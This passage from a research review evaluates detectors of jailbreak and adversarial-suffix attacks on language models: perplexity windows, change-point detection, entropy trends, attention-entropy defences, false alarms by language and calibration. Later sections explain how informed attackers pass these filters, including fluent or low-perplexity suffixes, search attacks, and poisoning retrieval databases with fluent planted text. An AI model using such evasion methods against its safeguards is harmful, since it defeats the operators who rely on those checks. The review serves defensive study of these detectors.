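| Vicuna-13B | 10 tokens | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 token | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

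Whole-prompt perplexity scored an F1 of 0.67 on every model, which looks respectable for a method that ranks prompts at random. But a detector that flags everything in a balanced set has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

If a score carries no information, the threshold with the best F1 will be one that flags nearly everything. The floor for F1 in this table is therefore 0.67 rather than zero. The best window on Llama 2 7B scores 0.07 above that floor, and CPD Online scores 0.15 above it.

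CPD Online's F1 lead of 0.03 on each of Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B could easily be noise, because its F1 varied between the five parts with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. Its larger lead on the two Llama models is more convincing.

CPD Online's lead over the best windows also widened when the harmless prompts were more unusual. Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the test with harmless prompts chosen to have two and then three times the attacks' perplexity, setting new thresholds each time. CPD Online's average F1 over the six models stayed at 0.81 to 0.82, while that of the best windows fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

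CPD Online also located attacks more precisely. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6 per cent of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix and not before it. The other 20.4 per cent were harmless prompts. For the window filters, the share with an alarm only inside the suffix ranged from 17 to 46 per cent. This count puts long windows at a disadvantage, since windows that straddle the start of the suffix go into a separate category. However, the share was only 46 per cent even for a one-token window, which cannot straddle the start.

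These percentages describe where the alarm goes off, which is some way into the suffix because the total takes time to build up. They do not measure the accuracy of the estimated starting point, which an operator would need to cut out the suffix and keep the request.

### Accumulation or entropy

Unlike a perplexity window, CPD Online accumulates deviations and uses entropy instead of surprisal. To separate the effects of these two differences, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran both methods on both signals with Llama 2 7B.

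| Method | F1 on surprisal | F1 on entropy | AUROC on surprisal | AUROC on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.14 with surprisal and by 0.12 with entropy. Surprisal did better than entropy with either method, so the paper's best result on this model came from the signal that the older filters already used, although entropy is the signal in the paper's title.

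They kept entropy for the main experiments because they argue that the system prompt supplies a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. The reason for this difference is not obvious, since the model also assigns a probability to each token of the system prompt. They compared surprisal with entropy on only one model, so surprisal may not be better on other models.

Surprisal does well here even though its average over the whole prompt is useless. Suppose an attack has a 20-token request at 2 nats per token and a 20-token suffix at 5 nats per token, while a harmless prompt has 40 tokens at 3.5 nats each. Both average 3.5 nats and have a perplexity of 33. With a baseline of 3 nats, a σ of 1 and no slack, CUSUM gives the attack a score of 40 and the harmless prompt a score of 20, because the attack's high-surprisal tokens are all together. But a harmless prompt of 80 tokens at 3.5 nats each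 would also score 40.

A slack of k = 0.5 would fix this in the example, lowering the attack's score to 30 and the harmless prompt's to zero at any length. In the benchmark, however, raising k from 0 to 0.5 lowered F1 on all six models when measured to three decimals, and on both Vicuna models CPD Online then had a lower F1 than the best window. Lowering k to −0.5 raised F1 to between 0.81 and 0.86.

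A negative slack adds half a unit for every token, so the score partly counts tokens. If the attacks tended to be longer than the harmless prompts, some of the improvement could have come from length alone. Alternatively, ordinary questions may have lower entropies than the system prompt, which would make a slack of zero already strict.

Accumulation does not always help this much. Itkin compared detectors of made-up content at one false alarm per 100 tokens. A linear score for each token took 31 tokens to react, a better score without accumulation took 18, and a recurrent network that carries evidence forward took 11 to 13. Accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. These delays include only the cases the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. The made-up stretches averaged about 11 tokens, so evidence had little time to build up.

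### Attacks left out of the tuning

In the main test, every attack method appears in both the data used to set the threshold and the test data. An operator will also face methods invented after the threshold was set. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore left one attack family out when setting the threshold, then tested the detector on that family and the harmless prompts. They repeated this for each family, with pools of three, four and five families.

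| Families in the pool | CPD Online, k = 0 | Best window | CPD Online, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

These F1 scores are averages over the six models. At k = 0, the setting used for the paper's main results, the advantage over windows disappears. At k = −0.5 a small advantage remains, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across cases.

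Much of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 to about 0.5 probably comes from the make-up of the test. A single family has only 100 to 312 attacks, so the set is no longer balanced if all 1,012 harmless prompts stay in. A detector that catches 85 per cent of attacks and flags 20 per cent of harmless prompts would have an F1 of 0.83 with equal numbers of each, but 0.59 with 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. The AUROC, which does not depend on the balance, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for CPD Online at k = −0.5 and was about the same for the windows.

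The comparison also favors the windows, because for each combination of model and left-out family, the table uses the window length that did best on that test. An operator could not have known that length in advance. These results suggest that CPD Online still ranks new kinds of suffix well, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen window on attacks it was not tuned on.

All five families put the suffix at the end of the user's message, so CPD Online has not been tested on attack strings at the beginning or on instructions hidden in a retrieved document. A jailbreak that wraps the entire request in a fictional scenario may have no change point to detect.

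### Trends inside the network

CPD Online uses the model's final next-token probabilities. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal earlier in the computation. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, then uses a fixed matrix to turn the last layer's internal state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that matrix to the state at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a rough version of the model's prediction at that depth, from which an entropy can be calculated for every token at every layer examined.

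They then tested whether these entropies rise or fall over the course of a prompt, using three measures of trend:

- Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs in which the later entropy is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the number of pairs.
- Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the rank of each entropy and its position.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

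For successive entropies of 4, 3, 3.5, 2 and 1 nats, the later value is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so Kendall's τ is −0.8. Three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. Neither figure depends on the size of the changes.

Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B. They paired each of three sets of harmful prompts with each of two sets of harmless ones and measured the entropies about two thirds of the way through each network. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairs.

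| Model | Direction in harmful prompts | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Down | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B | Down | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 7B | Up | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.800 |

The direction reverses between model families, so a monitor set up for Llama would rank prompts backwards on Gemma. Anyone using the method has to find the right direction for each model from labelled examples, and may have to do so again after further training.

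The paper presents these as results on jailbreaks, but the harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist largely of harmful requests with no trick to get around a refusal. The researchers did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma models were also base versions, without the chat and safety training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat. The experiment therefore shows a difference between sets of harmful and harmless requests, but gives little evidence that this difference would reveal an attack in progress.

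Even that difference may not be due to harmfulness. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests in topic and wording, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. One of these prompts is a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and its entropies fall steeply on Llama, as those of harmful prompts do.

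They attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups. But overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5, and against StrongREJECT it was 0.090 on Llama, which means the harmless prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91 per cent of pairs. Such a strong separation in the wrong direction suggests that the measure responds to some property of the datasets, such as the length or form of the prompts.

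The paper's layer-by-layer results also suggest that prompt length may explain the separation between groups. On Llama, the highest token entropy at the first layer examined, before the model has done much with the context, separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.930. A maximum tends to be higher in a longer prompt, and the experiments include no comparison with length or perplexity that could rule out this explanation.

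Those results also weaken the claim that trends matter much more than levels. Near the final layer, average entropy reaches an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, not far below the best trend measure. It reaches only 0.638 on Gemma, so trends are at least more consistent across models.

### Entropy while the model writes

A monitor can also follow the tokens the model generates. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer et al., 2026) uses a weighted entropy score over the first ten new tokens. It reports clear separation between benign, malicious and adversarial prompts on models including Llama, Vicuna and Mistral. The score is static, like that of a perplexity filter.

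*DualSentinel* (2026) looks for sustained low entropy, the opposite direction from CPD Online. It targets attacks that make a model produce a particular output, for instance through a hidden trigger. The model's entropy stays low and steady while it writes that output. Harmless answers can also be highly predictable, so a low-entropy stretch only starts a second check. The system pauses the answer, changes the task in the prompt and runs the model again. If entropy stays low despite the new task, the system treats the input as an attack.

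*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a different quantity, attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens when it processes a new one. It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. If four earlier tokens get shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the attention entropy is 0.68. It does not directly measure how probable the next token is.

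TERM compares the attention entropy of the most recent tokens with its level at the end of the prompt, so each prompt supplies its own baseline. It scales the difference by its recent typical size and converts it into an activation η between 0 and 1. Then it accumulates the activations:

C(t) = ρ × C(t−1) + (1 − ρ) × η(t)

This is a fading average, whereas CUSUM keeps a full running total. With the default ρ of 0.5, a single activation of 1 followed by zeros gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and has almost disappeared after five or six tokens.

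As C rises, the system intervenes by shrinking and eventually reversing the change one layer makes to the model's internal state. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of blocked attacks from 38 to 97 per cent, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. It also lowered refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent. Without accumulation, the system still blocked 94 per cent of attacks but refused 83.4 per cent of the harmless requests. Without the prompt's own baseline, it refused 77.8 per cent of them.

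Those figures measure a defence, which can work well without detecting attacks reliably. Dang and colleagues tested detection separately, with the intervention switched off, on 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless ones for each of three models. They set the thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless runs in the tuning data. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts detected by a given step, where step 1 comes before the first generated token.

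| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated attention signal, direction adjusted | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |

Accumulation made detection earlier but hardly changed the total number of attacks detected. More than half of the eventual detections came at step 1, from the prompt alone. Next-token entropy, the quantity closest to surprisal, detected only 16 per cent of the attacks. This is a poor result for detecting jailbreaks from the raw uncertainty of the model's own output, but it does not rule out the score of Rubenbauer and colleagues, which weights the tokens and was tested on other attacks.

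The direction adjustment also matters because the signal detected almost none of the jailbreak prompts in the form the defence uses, where a higher C means a stronger intervention. The defence's success is therefore hard to attribute to C detecting attacks, and Dang and colleagues themselves call C a control signal, not a label of harm.

The results depended heavily on the choice of harmless text, as they did for the trends inside the network. Attention entropy separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly at the best layers, but when the comparison text was ordinary harmless instructions, the AUROC was near or below 0.5 at many layers.

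The signal also fluctuates in individual runs on harmless prompts, and C often rises above zero. The direction-adjusted monitor raised a false alarm on 4.4 per cent of harmless runs, compared with 5.1 per cent for plain attention entropy. But its false alarms lasted longer, because accumulation prolongs any deviation.

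## How often harmless text is flagged

Surprisal detectors flag improbable text, and much of what people send to a chatbot is improbable for harmless reasons. Published false-positive rates for perplexity filters range from 0.04 per cent to 99 per cent. Much of that spread comes from which harmless text the researchers tested and where they set the threshold.

### Ordinary text with high surprisal

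Some harmless text is unpredictable by design. An access key made of random letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each character. If the tokeniser puts two characters in each token, even a perfect language model would have an average surprisal of at least ln(62²), or 8.3 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 3,844. URLs, file names and order numbers often contain similar strings. Shi and colleagues list URLs, code and mathematics as content with naturally high perplexity, and warn that a single threshold may not suit every topic.

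Filters may flag harmless code and formulas if the scoring model saw too few of them in training. Code and formulas follow strict rules, so a model that has seen enough of them can predict much of what comes next, but several filters use GPT-2, which was trained mainly on web pages. Specialist jargon may be flagged for the same reason. For example, a drug name that is routine in a hospital may be very rare in the scorer's training text.

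A typing error raises surprisal at more than one token. "Leaves" may be a single token, but "laeves" splits into fragments that rarely follow one another, and the misspelling also makes the next word harder to predict.

The scorer has less text to learn from in less-represented languages, and tokenisers tend to break that text into smaller pieces. In an example from *Broken-Token*, GPT-2 splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. Small pieces can also lower the average surprisal, because the second half of a split character is often easy to guess from the first. A perplexity of 200 can therefore be normal in one language and extreme in another.

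Very short prompts score high because one rare token dominates the average. If a three-token prompt has one token at 12 nats and two at 3 nats, its perplexity is 403. If the same rare token appears in a 30-token prompt whose other tokens are at 3 nats each, the perplexity is 27.

No study that names these kinds of text measured a false-positive rate for any one of them. Alon and Kamfonas plotted the perplexities of seven harmless datasets, including one of requests about Python code, but did not report how many prompts in each would exceed a given threshold. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, which documents a perplexity check in the NeMo Guardrails software, warns of "significantly more false positives" on non-English text and code but gives no figure. For URLs, typing errors, jargon and short prompts, the evidence is a list of examples.

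### Everyday instructions

In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Jain and colleagues ran their two filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions for chat models. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench. The table gives the share of these harmless AlpacaEval prompts that passed.

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88.9% | 85.2% |
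| Falcon-7B | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT-7B | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless instructions and the windowed filter 8.9 per cent. The rates varied widely between models. On the same instructions, the windowed filter flagged 2.5 per cent with ChatGLM and 16.1 per cent with Guanaco. Some of this spread may arise because each model computed its own perplexities and each threshold depended on a single AdvBench prompt or window. The windowed filter flagged fewer instructions than the whole-prompt filter with ChatGLM and MPT because its separate threshold happened to be more lenient.

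Jain and colleagues called losing one in ten harmless queries "untenable". They suggested sending flagged prompts to further defences instead of rejecting them.

NVIDIA reports a far lower false-positive rate for a check that computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt under a larger version of GPT-2. The check flagged 0.04 per cent of harmless prompts and caught 49 of 50 GCG attacks. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those 50 attacks, about 1,846, so the check was certain to catch 49 of them. The false-positive rate is more informative, but it was measured only on English prompts from four datasets. The check also examines only strings of more than 20 words, so it avoids the false positives that other filters produce on short messages. A longer message that ends with a random access key could still exceed the threshold.

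NVIDIA's second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it targets long, predictable text such as the templates of human-written jailbreaks. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, above the default threshold of 89.79. This check flagged 7.44 per cent of harmless prompts and caught only 31 per cent of jailbreaks. Many of the false alarms were prompts that resembled an operator's system instructions. The highest score in the collection, 3,419, belonged to a harmless prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch a jailbreak would also have flagged that prompt.

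### The choice of harmless text

AlpacaEval and AdvBench both consist largely of clean English. Alshaalan and Rodrigues made their harmless set much harder by matching its perplexities to those of fluent attacks. They do not state CPD Online's false-positive rate on that set, but it follows from two figures they do give for Llama 2 7B: an F1 of 0.82 and a precision of 79.6 per cent, the share of triggered prompts that were attacks. Solving the F1 formula for recall gives

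recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.82 × 0.796 / (1.592 − 0.82) ≈ 0.85

The set has equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, so

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.85 × 0.204 / 0.796 ≈ 0.22

CPD Online therefore flagged about 22 per cent of the harmless prompts. By the same calculation, the best window filter on that model flagged about 42 per cent. Both figures are approximate, because the F1 scores are averages over five test parts while the precision comes from one overall threshold.

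In a separate experiment, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured false-positive rates directly. They used the same 724 attacks throughout and drew three sets of nearly 800 harmless prompts. The first set had perplexities equal to those of the fluent attacks, the second twice as high, and the third three times as high.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | CPD Online, harmless flagged | CPD Online, attacks caught | 15-token window, harmless flagged | 15-token window, attacks caught |
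|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the attacks' | 29% | 84% | 37% | 82% |
| Twice as high | 20% | 83% | 49% | 80% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

The 99 per cent figure is partly due to choosing the threshold with the best F1, which can flag almost everything when the detector is weak. The window filter's AUROC in that row was still 0.67, so a stricter threshold would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

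CPD Online's false-positive rate fell as the perplexity of harmless prompts rose. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to steady entropy in harmless text, which gives CUSUM no lasting shift to accumulate even when perplexity is high. Prompt length could also have contributed, because short prompts often have high perplexity and contain fewer tokens over which the running total can grow.

They chose new thresholds for every row, so the table does not show what happens when the traffic changes but the threshold stays the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC*, mainly on detectors that use a model's internal states. They set each threshold to flag 5 per cent of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless messages from real users.

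One of these detectors, MTK, compares a model's internal states on a prompt with its states on 1,600 known harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama 2 it flagged 23.6 per cent of harmless messages from ToxicChat and 20.0 per cent from WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic. On ToxicChat the rate was 11.6 per cent with Llama 3, 25.2 per cent with Vicuna and 27.2 per cent with Mistral. Chance cannot explain why these rates are so far above the 5 per cent the threshold was set for, because with 200 calibration prompts the true rate typically varies by only about 1.5 percentage points.

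These rates are not for surprisal, but setting a perplexity threshold on curated prompts also assumes that live traffic will resemble those prompts. Mura and colleagues took the 0.5 per cent rate built into their sliding-window filter from instruction datasets, and Shi and colleagues took their 1 per cent from harmless emails. Neither figure measures how often the filter would flag a programmer's pasted error log.

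The false-positive rate of classifiers that judge meaning also depends on the harmless text they are tested on, though different kinds of text trigger them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three trained prompt-injection detectors on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. The detectors flagged 46, 19 and 13 per cent of the prompts. Shi and colleagues used a general safety classifier that flagged 31.1 per cent of harmless examples with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1 per cent with Flash. These rates were probably high because the examples were spam emails, which resemble the content the classifier learned to block.

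### Alarms when attacks are rare

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also built a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2 per cent of them attacks, to imitate live traffic. They based this share on logs of real deployments, where 3 to 10 per cent of inputs were toxic or unsafe. Most toxic messages contain no machine-made suffix, so the attacks CPD Online looks for probably make up a smaller share of real traffic.

The figures in the next table are calculated from the rates above, not measured. They assume 10,000 messages and 85 per cent recall throughout.

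| Attacks in 10,000 messages | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 22% | 357 | 2,108 | 14.5% |
| 420 | 0.5% | 357 | 48 | 88% |
| 10 | 22% | 8.5 | 2,198 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8.5 | 50 | 15% |

If 22 per cent of harmless messages trigger an alarm, about six alarms in seven would be false even with 420 attacks. Cutting that rate to 0.5 per cent makes most alarms correct. But if only one message in a thousand is an attack, the share of correct alarms drops back to 15 per cent, even at the lower rate.

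The 22 per cent comes from harmless prompts that the researchers chose to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower. The 0.5 per cent rows assume that recall stays at 85 per cent, which is optimistic because raising a detector's threshold, the usual way to reduce false alarms, also lets more attacks through. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a 2026 evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, found that several with high AUROCs performed poorly under a strict limit on false positives.

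For comparison, the first version of Llama Guard had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.77 on the 4.2 per cent stream, which implies that it flagged about 1.1 per cent of harmless prompts. That is a twentieth of CPD Online's estimated rate at the same recall. The true gap may be smaller, because the two rates come from different sets of harmless text and a classifier that judges meaning is unlikely to flag text for high perplexity alone.

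False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a filter flags 0.5 per cent of harmless messages, and flags each one independently, a conversation with 40 harmless user messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Whose messages the filters flag

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 5 per cent of harmless messages are in Finnish, and a filter flags a tenth of those and nothing else. Its overall rate is 0.5 per cent, which looks excellent, but Finnish speakers receive every false alarm.

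Measurements of such differences are scarce. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's main benchmark includes TyDiQA questions in many languages, but they do not break their results down by language. Matching the prompts to the attacks by perplexity also makes them a poor sample of any language, because it excludes prompts with perplexity far above the attacks'. For the experiment with raised perplexities, they removed Swahili and Finnish to avoid "extreme tokenization artifacts". This keeps the artefacts from distorting the comparison between detectors, but speakers of those two languages are among the people most likely to be affected by them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend that operators audit false-positive rates across languages and subject areas.

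The clearest evidence of a language effect comes from *Broken-Token*, whose filter detects encoded text by its low number of characters per token, not by surprisal. On about 120,000 prompts, all derived from English, the filter was more than 99 per cent accurate with each of four tokenisers. When its developers added Chinese and Arabic, it became much worse at telling ordinary text from encoded text, because ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token.

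Their remedy is to run GPT-2's tokeniser as well, since it breaks up Chinese and Arabic characters in a recognisable way, and to treat such text separately. This would not help with languages in the Latin alphabet whose words the tokeniser also splits into short pieces. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, so how to handle it is still an open question.

People who write in a second language may face more false alarms because misspellings and unusual word choices raise surprisal. They may also use simpler, more common words, which lower it. None of the perplexity studies discussed here compared writers by first language, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

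### Recalibration and its guarantees

The simplest repair is to set the threshold again on harmless messages from the service itself. To flag a share α of them, the operator sorts their scores and puts the threshold where that share lies above it:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

For similar messages in future, the false-positive rate will be close to the target α, with a typical error of about √(α(1 − α)/n), where n is the number of calibration messages. For Mura and colleagues' 600 prompts and a target of 0.5 per cent, the typical error is 0.3 percentage points, more than half the target.

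Recalibration controls false alarms but does not make the detector better at separating attacks from harmless text. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' messages, false-positive rates came closer to their targets, but the detector then missed most jailbreaks of some kinds, including kinds on which it had a high AUROC. *Regime-Dependent* mentions temperature scaling, a common method for correcting overconfident probabilities, as a possible remedy. But for a detector with two outcomes, it leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so it cannot improve recall at a given false-positive rate.

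Live messages also come without labels, so undetected attacks in the calibration set make the filter too lenient. Suppose an operator calibrates on 10,000 live messages, and the 100 with the highest scores are undetected attacks. A threshold that flags the top 0.5 per cent catches 50 of those attacks, misses the other 50, and flags no harmless messages.

Conformal calibration replaces the approximate rate with a strict bound. The operator sorts n harmless scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

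k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The next harmless message then has a probability of at most α of scoring above the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores, because it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. For 600 prompts and a target of 0.5 per cent, k is 598, so only two calibration prompts may score above the threshold. Mura and colleagues allowed three, which gives a bound of 4/601, or 0.67 per cent.

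The bound requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration messages and the new one would be just as probable in any other order. A threshold set on curated instructions therefore has no guarantee on live traffic, and a threshold set in January has none in June if users have since started to paste in more code. The bound also applies to an average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular threshold can exceed it. It covers only the type of error that the operator calibrated for. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on attacks, so its guarantee applies to the share of attacks stopped and does not limit false alarms.

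The bound applies to traffic as a whole, so a filter that flags only Finnish could still meet it. Calibrating each language separately gives each its own bound, but only if the system can identify the language, which is difficult for short or mixed-language messages. A bound of 0.5 per cent requires at least 199 harmless messages per language. With exactly 199, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one unusual message can set it, as one AdvBench prompt did for Jain and colleagues. A language with higher surprisal would get a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms for its speakers but let through more attacks written in it.

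## How well the detectors hold against adaptive attackers

Calibration controls how often a filter flags harmless text, but it cannot guarantee what share of attacks the filter stops, because an adaptive attacker knows about the filter and designs the attack to pass it. Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and the few adaptive tests of perplexity filters gave much worse results.

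### Harmful text in ordinary words

Some attacks pass without any adaptation, because a harmful request in ordinary words gives a perplexity filter nothing to find.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter with ten-token windows on 100 jailbreak prompts, collected largely from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub. The prompts use role-play and invented scenarios in fluent prose, and they do not target any particular filter. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The researchers report this as zero detections in 3,000 records, counting each prompt once for every combination of six target models and five thresholds.

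Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold would have helped without also rejecting most harmless text. But they do not give the filter's false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell how strict even the lowest threshold was. A stricter filter might have caught some of the prompts, since the one Mura and colleagues built stopped the fluent AutoDAN templates.

Harmful documents can be fluent too. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they retrieve relevant texts from a database before answering a question. An attacker may be able to plant false texts in that database. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five such texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts. In one test, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of the questions.

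A perplexity threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of the database would mean about 27,000 false alarms. The attack did not try to evade a filter, but GPT-4 had written much of the planted text, so it read normally.

It is unclear which model produced Zou and colleagues' perplexities, which weakens this result. They name cl100k_base as the source, but that is a tokeniser and assigns no probabilities. Shi and colleagues' Gemini 1.5 experiment still supports the same conclusion, since their filter detected none of the readable instructions planted in emails.

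### What attackers may know

An attacker may know nothing about the defence, like the people whose prompts Pratap and colleagues collected. An attacker who knows the method can build a similar filter and test attacks on it. An attacker who also knows the exact scoring model and threshold can check privately whether each attack would pass before sending it.

Jain and colleagues call a setting white-box when the attacker has full knowledge and gray-box when key parts stay secret. They regard gray-box robustness as the practical goal and white-box robustness as an aspiration, because companies such as OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret. Someone who has a model's parameters doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train its refusals away.

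Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, instead assume the attacker has full knowledge, because attacks developed on one model often work on others. This assumption is reasonable for perplexity filters even when the protected model is secret, since several of these filters use GPT-2, which anyone can download.

### Perplexity filters against informed attackers

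In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested their two filters against white-box attacks designed to be both fluent and effective. Attacks fluent enough to pass the whole-prompt filter usually lost much of their effect, and only about 20 per cent of them passed the windowed filter. Attacks made even more fluent worked no better than harmful requests without any attack text.

Three variants of the attack passed the ten-token filter 17, 27 and 32 per cent of the time. The variant that passed most often was also the most effective, succeeding in 52 per cent of cases before filtering. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, about 17 per cent of its attempts would have done both.

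Jain and colleagues attribute the filters' success to how hard it is for an attacker to search through possible texts. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. They limit their conclusion to the search methods available at the time.

The Purple Problem study reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a year later. Instead of judging harmfulness, it counted an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", which left no room for dispute. Kim and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word and added a perplexity filter. This combination stopped every unadapted GCG suffix, but against adapted inputs it prevented the word in 0, 6.7 and 24.2 per cent of cases on the three models.

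Almost all the adapted inputs had lower perplexity than any natural prompt, so a filter that flags high perplexity could have caught them only by flagging every natural prompt too. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have worked. But on this evidence, a filter that also flagged unusually low perplexity would have caught nearly all of these inputs. NVIDIA's second check is similar in that it looks for long, predictable text. An attacker who knew about the lower limit could adapt to it too.

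In both the 2023 and 2024 studies, informed attackers were able to get past a whole-prompt filter. The results differ on whether the attack still works afterwards, because the attackers had to make different things probable. In the 2023 test, they had to make the attack text itself probable, and the changes that made it fluent also made it less effective. In the Purple Problem, only the average over the whole input had to be probable, so the attack text did not have to become fluent. A windowed filter might still have found that text, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

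Boreiko and colleagues found that attackers who know about a windowed filter can often beat it too. They argue that the low attack success rates reported in 2023 reflected weak attacks and made the filters seem more secure than they were. They compared filters using PRS, a stronger search-based attack, on 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with each filter set to pass 99.9 per cent of harmless text.

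| Filter | Success of the adapted attack | Median computation per attack, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram, windowed | 62% | 1.5 |
| Neural, windowed | 62% | 6.8 |
| Neural, whole prompt | 62% | 6.8 |

The last row reuses the attacks made for the neural windowed filter, all of which also passed the whole-prompt filter. With only 50 requests, each 62 per cent success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the filters may not be equally strong. But the table shows that attacks could pass a windowed filter with a neural scorer, the type that had looked robust in 2023, and still work.

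Part of the gap between the 2023 and 2025 results comes from how strict the filters were. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9 per cent of everyday instructions, about 90 times the rate that Boreiko and colleagues allowed. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their bigram filter until only 95 per cent of normal text passed, the same attack's success rate rarely rose above 25 per cent.

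An operator can therefore gain robustness by accepting more false alarms, but users writing in some languages would face far more of them than users writing in others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 plain requests into other languages and ran them through the bigram filter at its original, lenient threshold. The filter rejected 69 per cent of the requests in Finnish and 29 per cent in German, but 0.3 per cent of the English originals and none in Chinese. A tighter threshold would reject even more of the Finnish requests.

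Attacks that reword a request while keeping its meaning avoid most of this trade-off. Mura and colleagues found that their sliding-window filter flagged such prompts about as rarely as the original requests.

### Change detection against informed attackers

Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test CPD Online against attackers who knew about it, but they warn in their impact statement that attackers could minimise entropy shifts.

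The method looks most vulnerable to fluent suffixes. With suffixes generated by AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, the running total rises slowly and varies widely between prompts, so the message may end before the total reaches the threshold.

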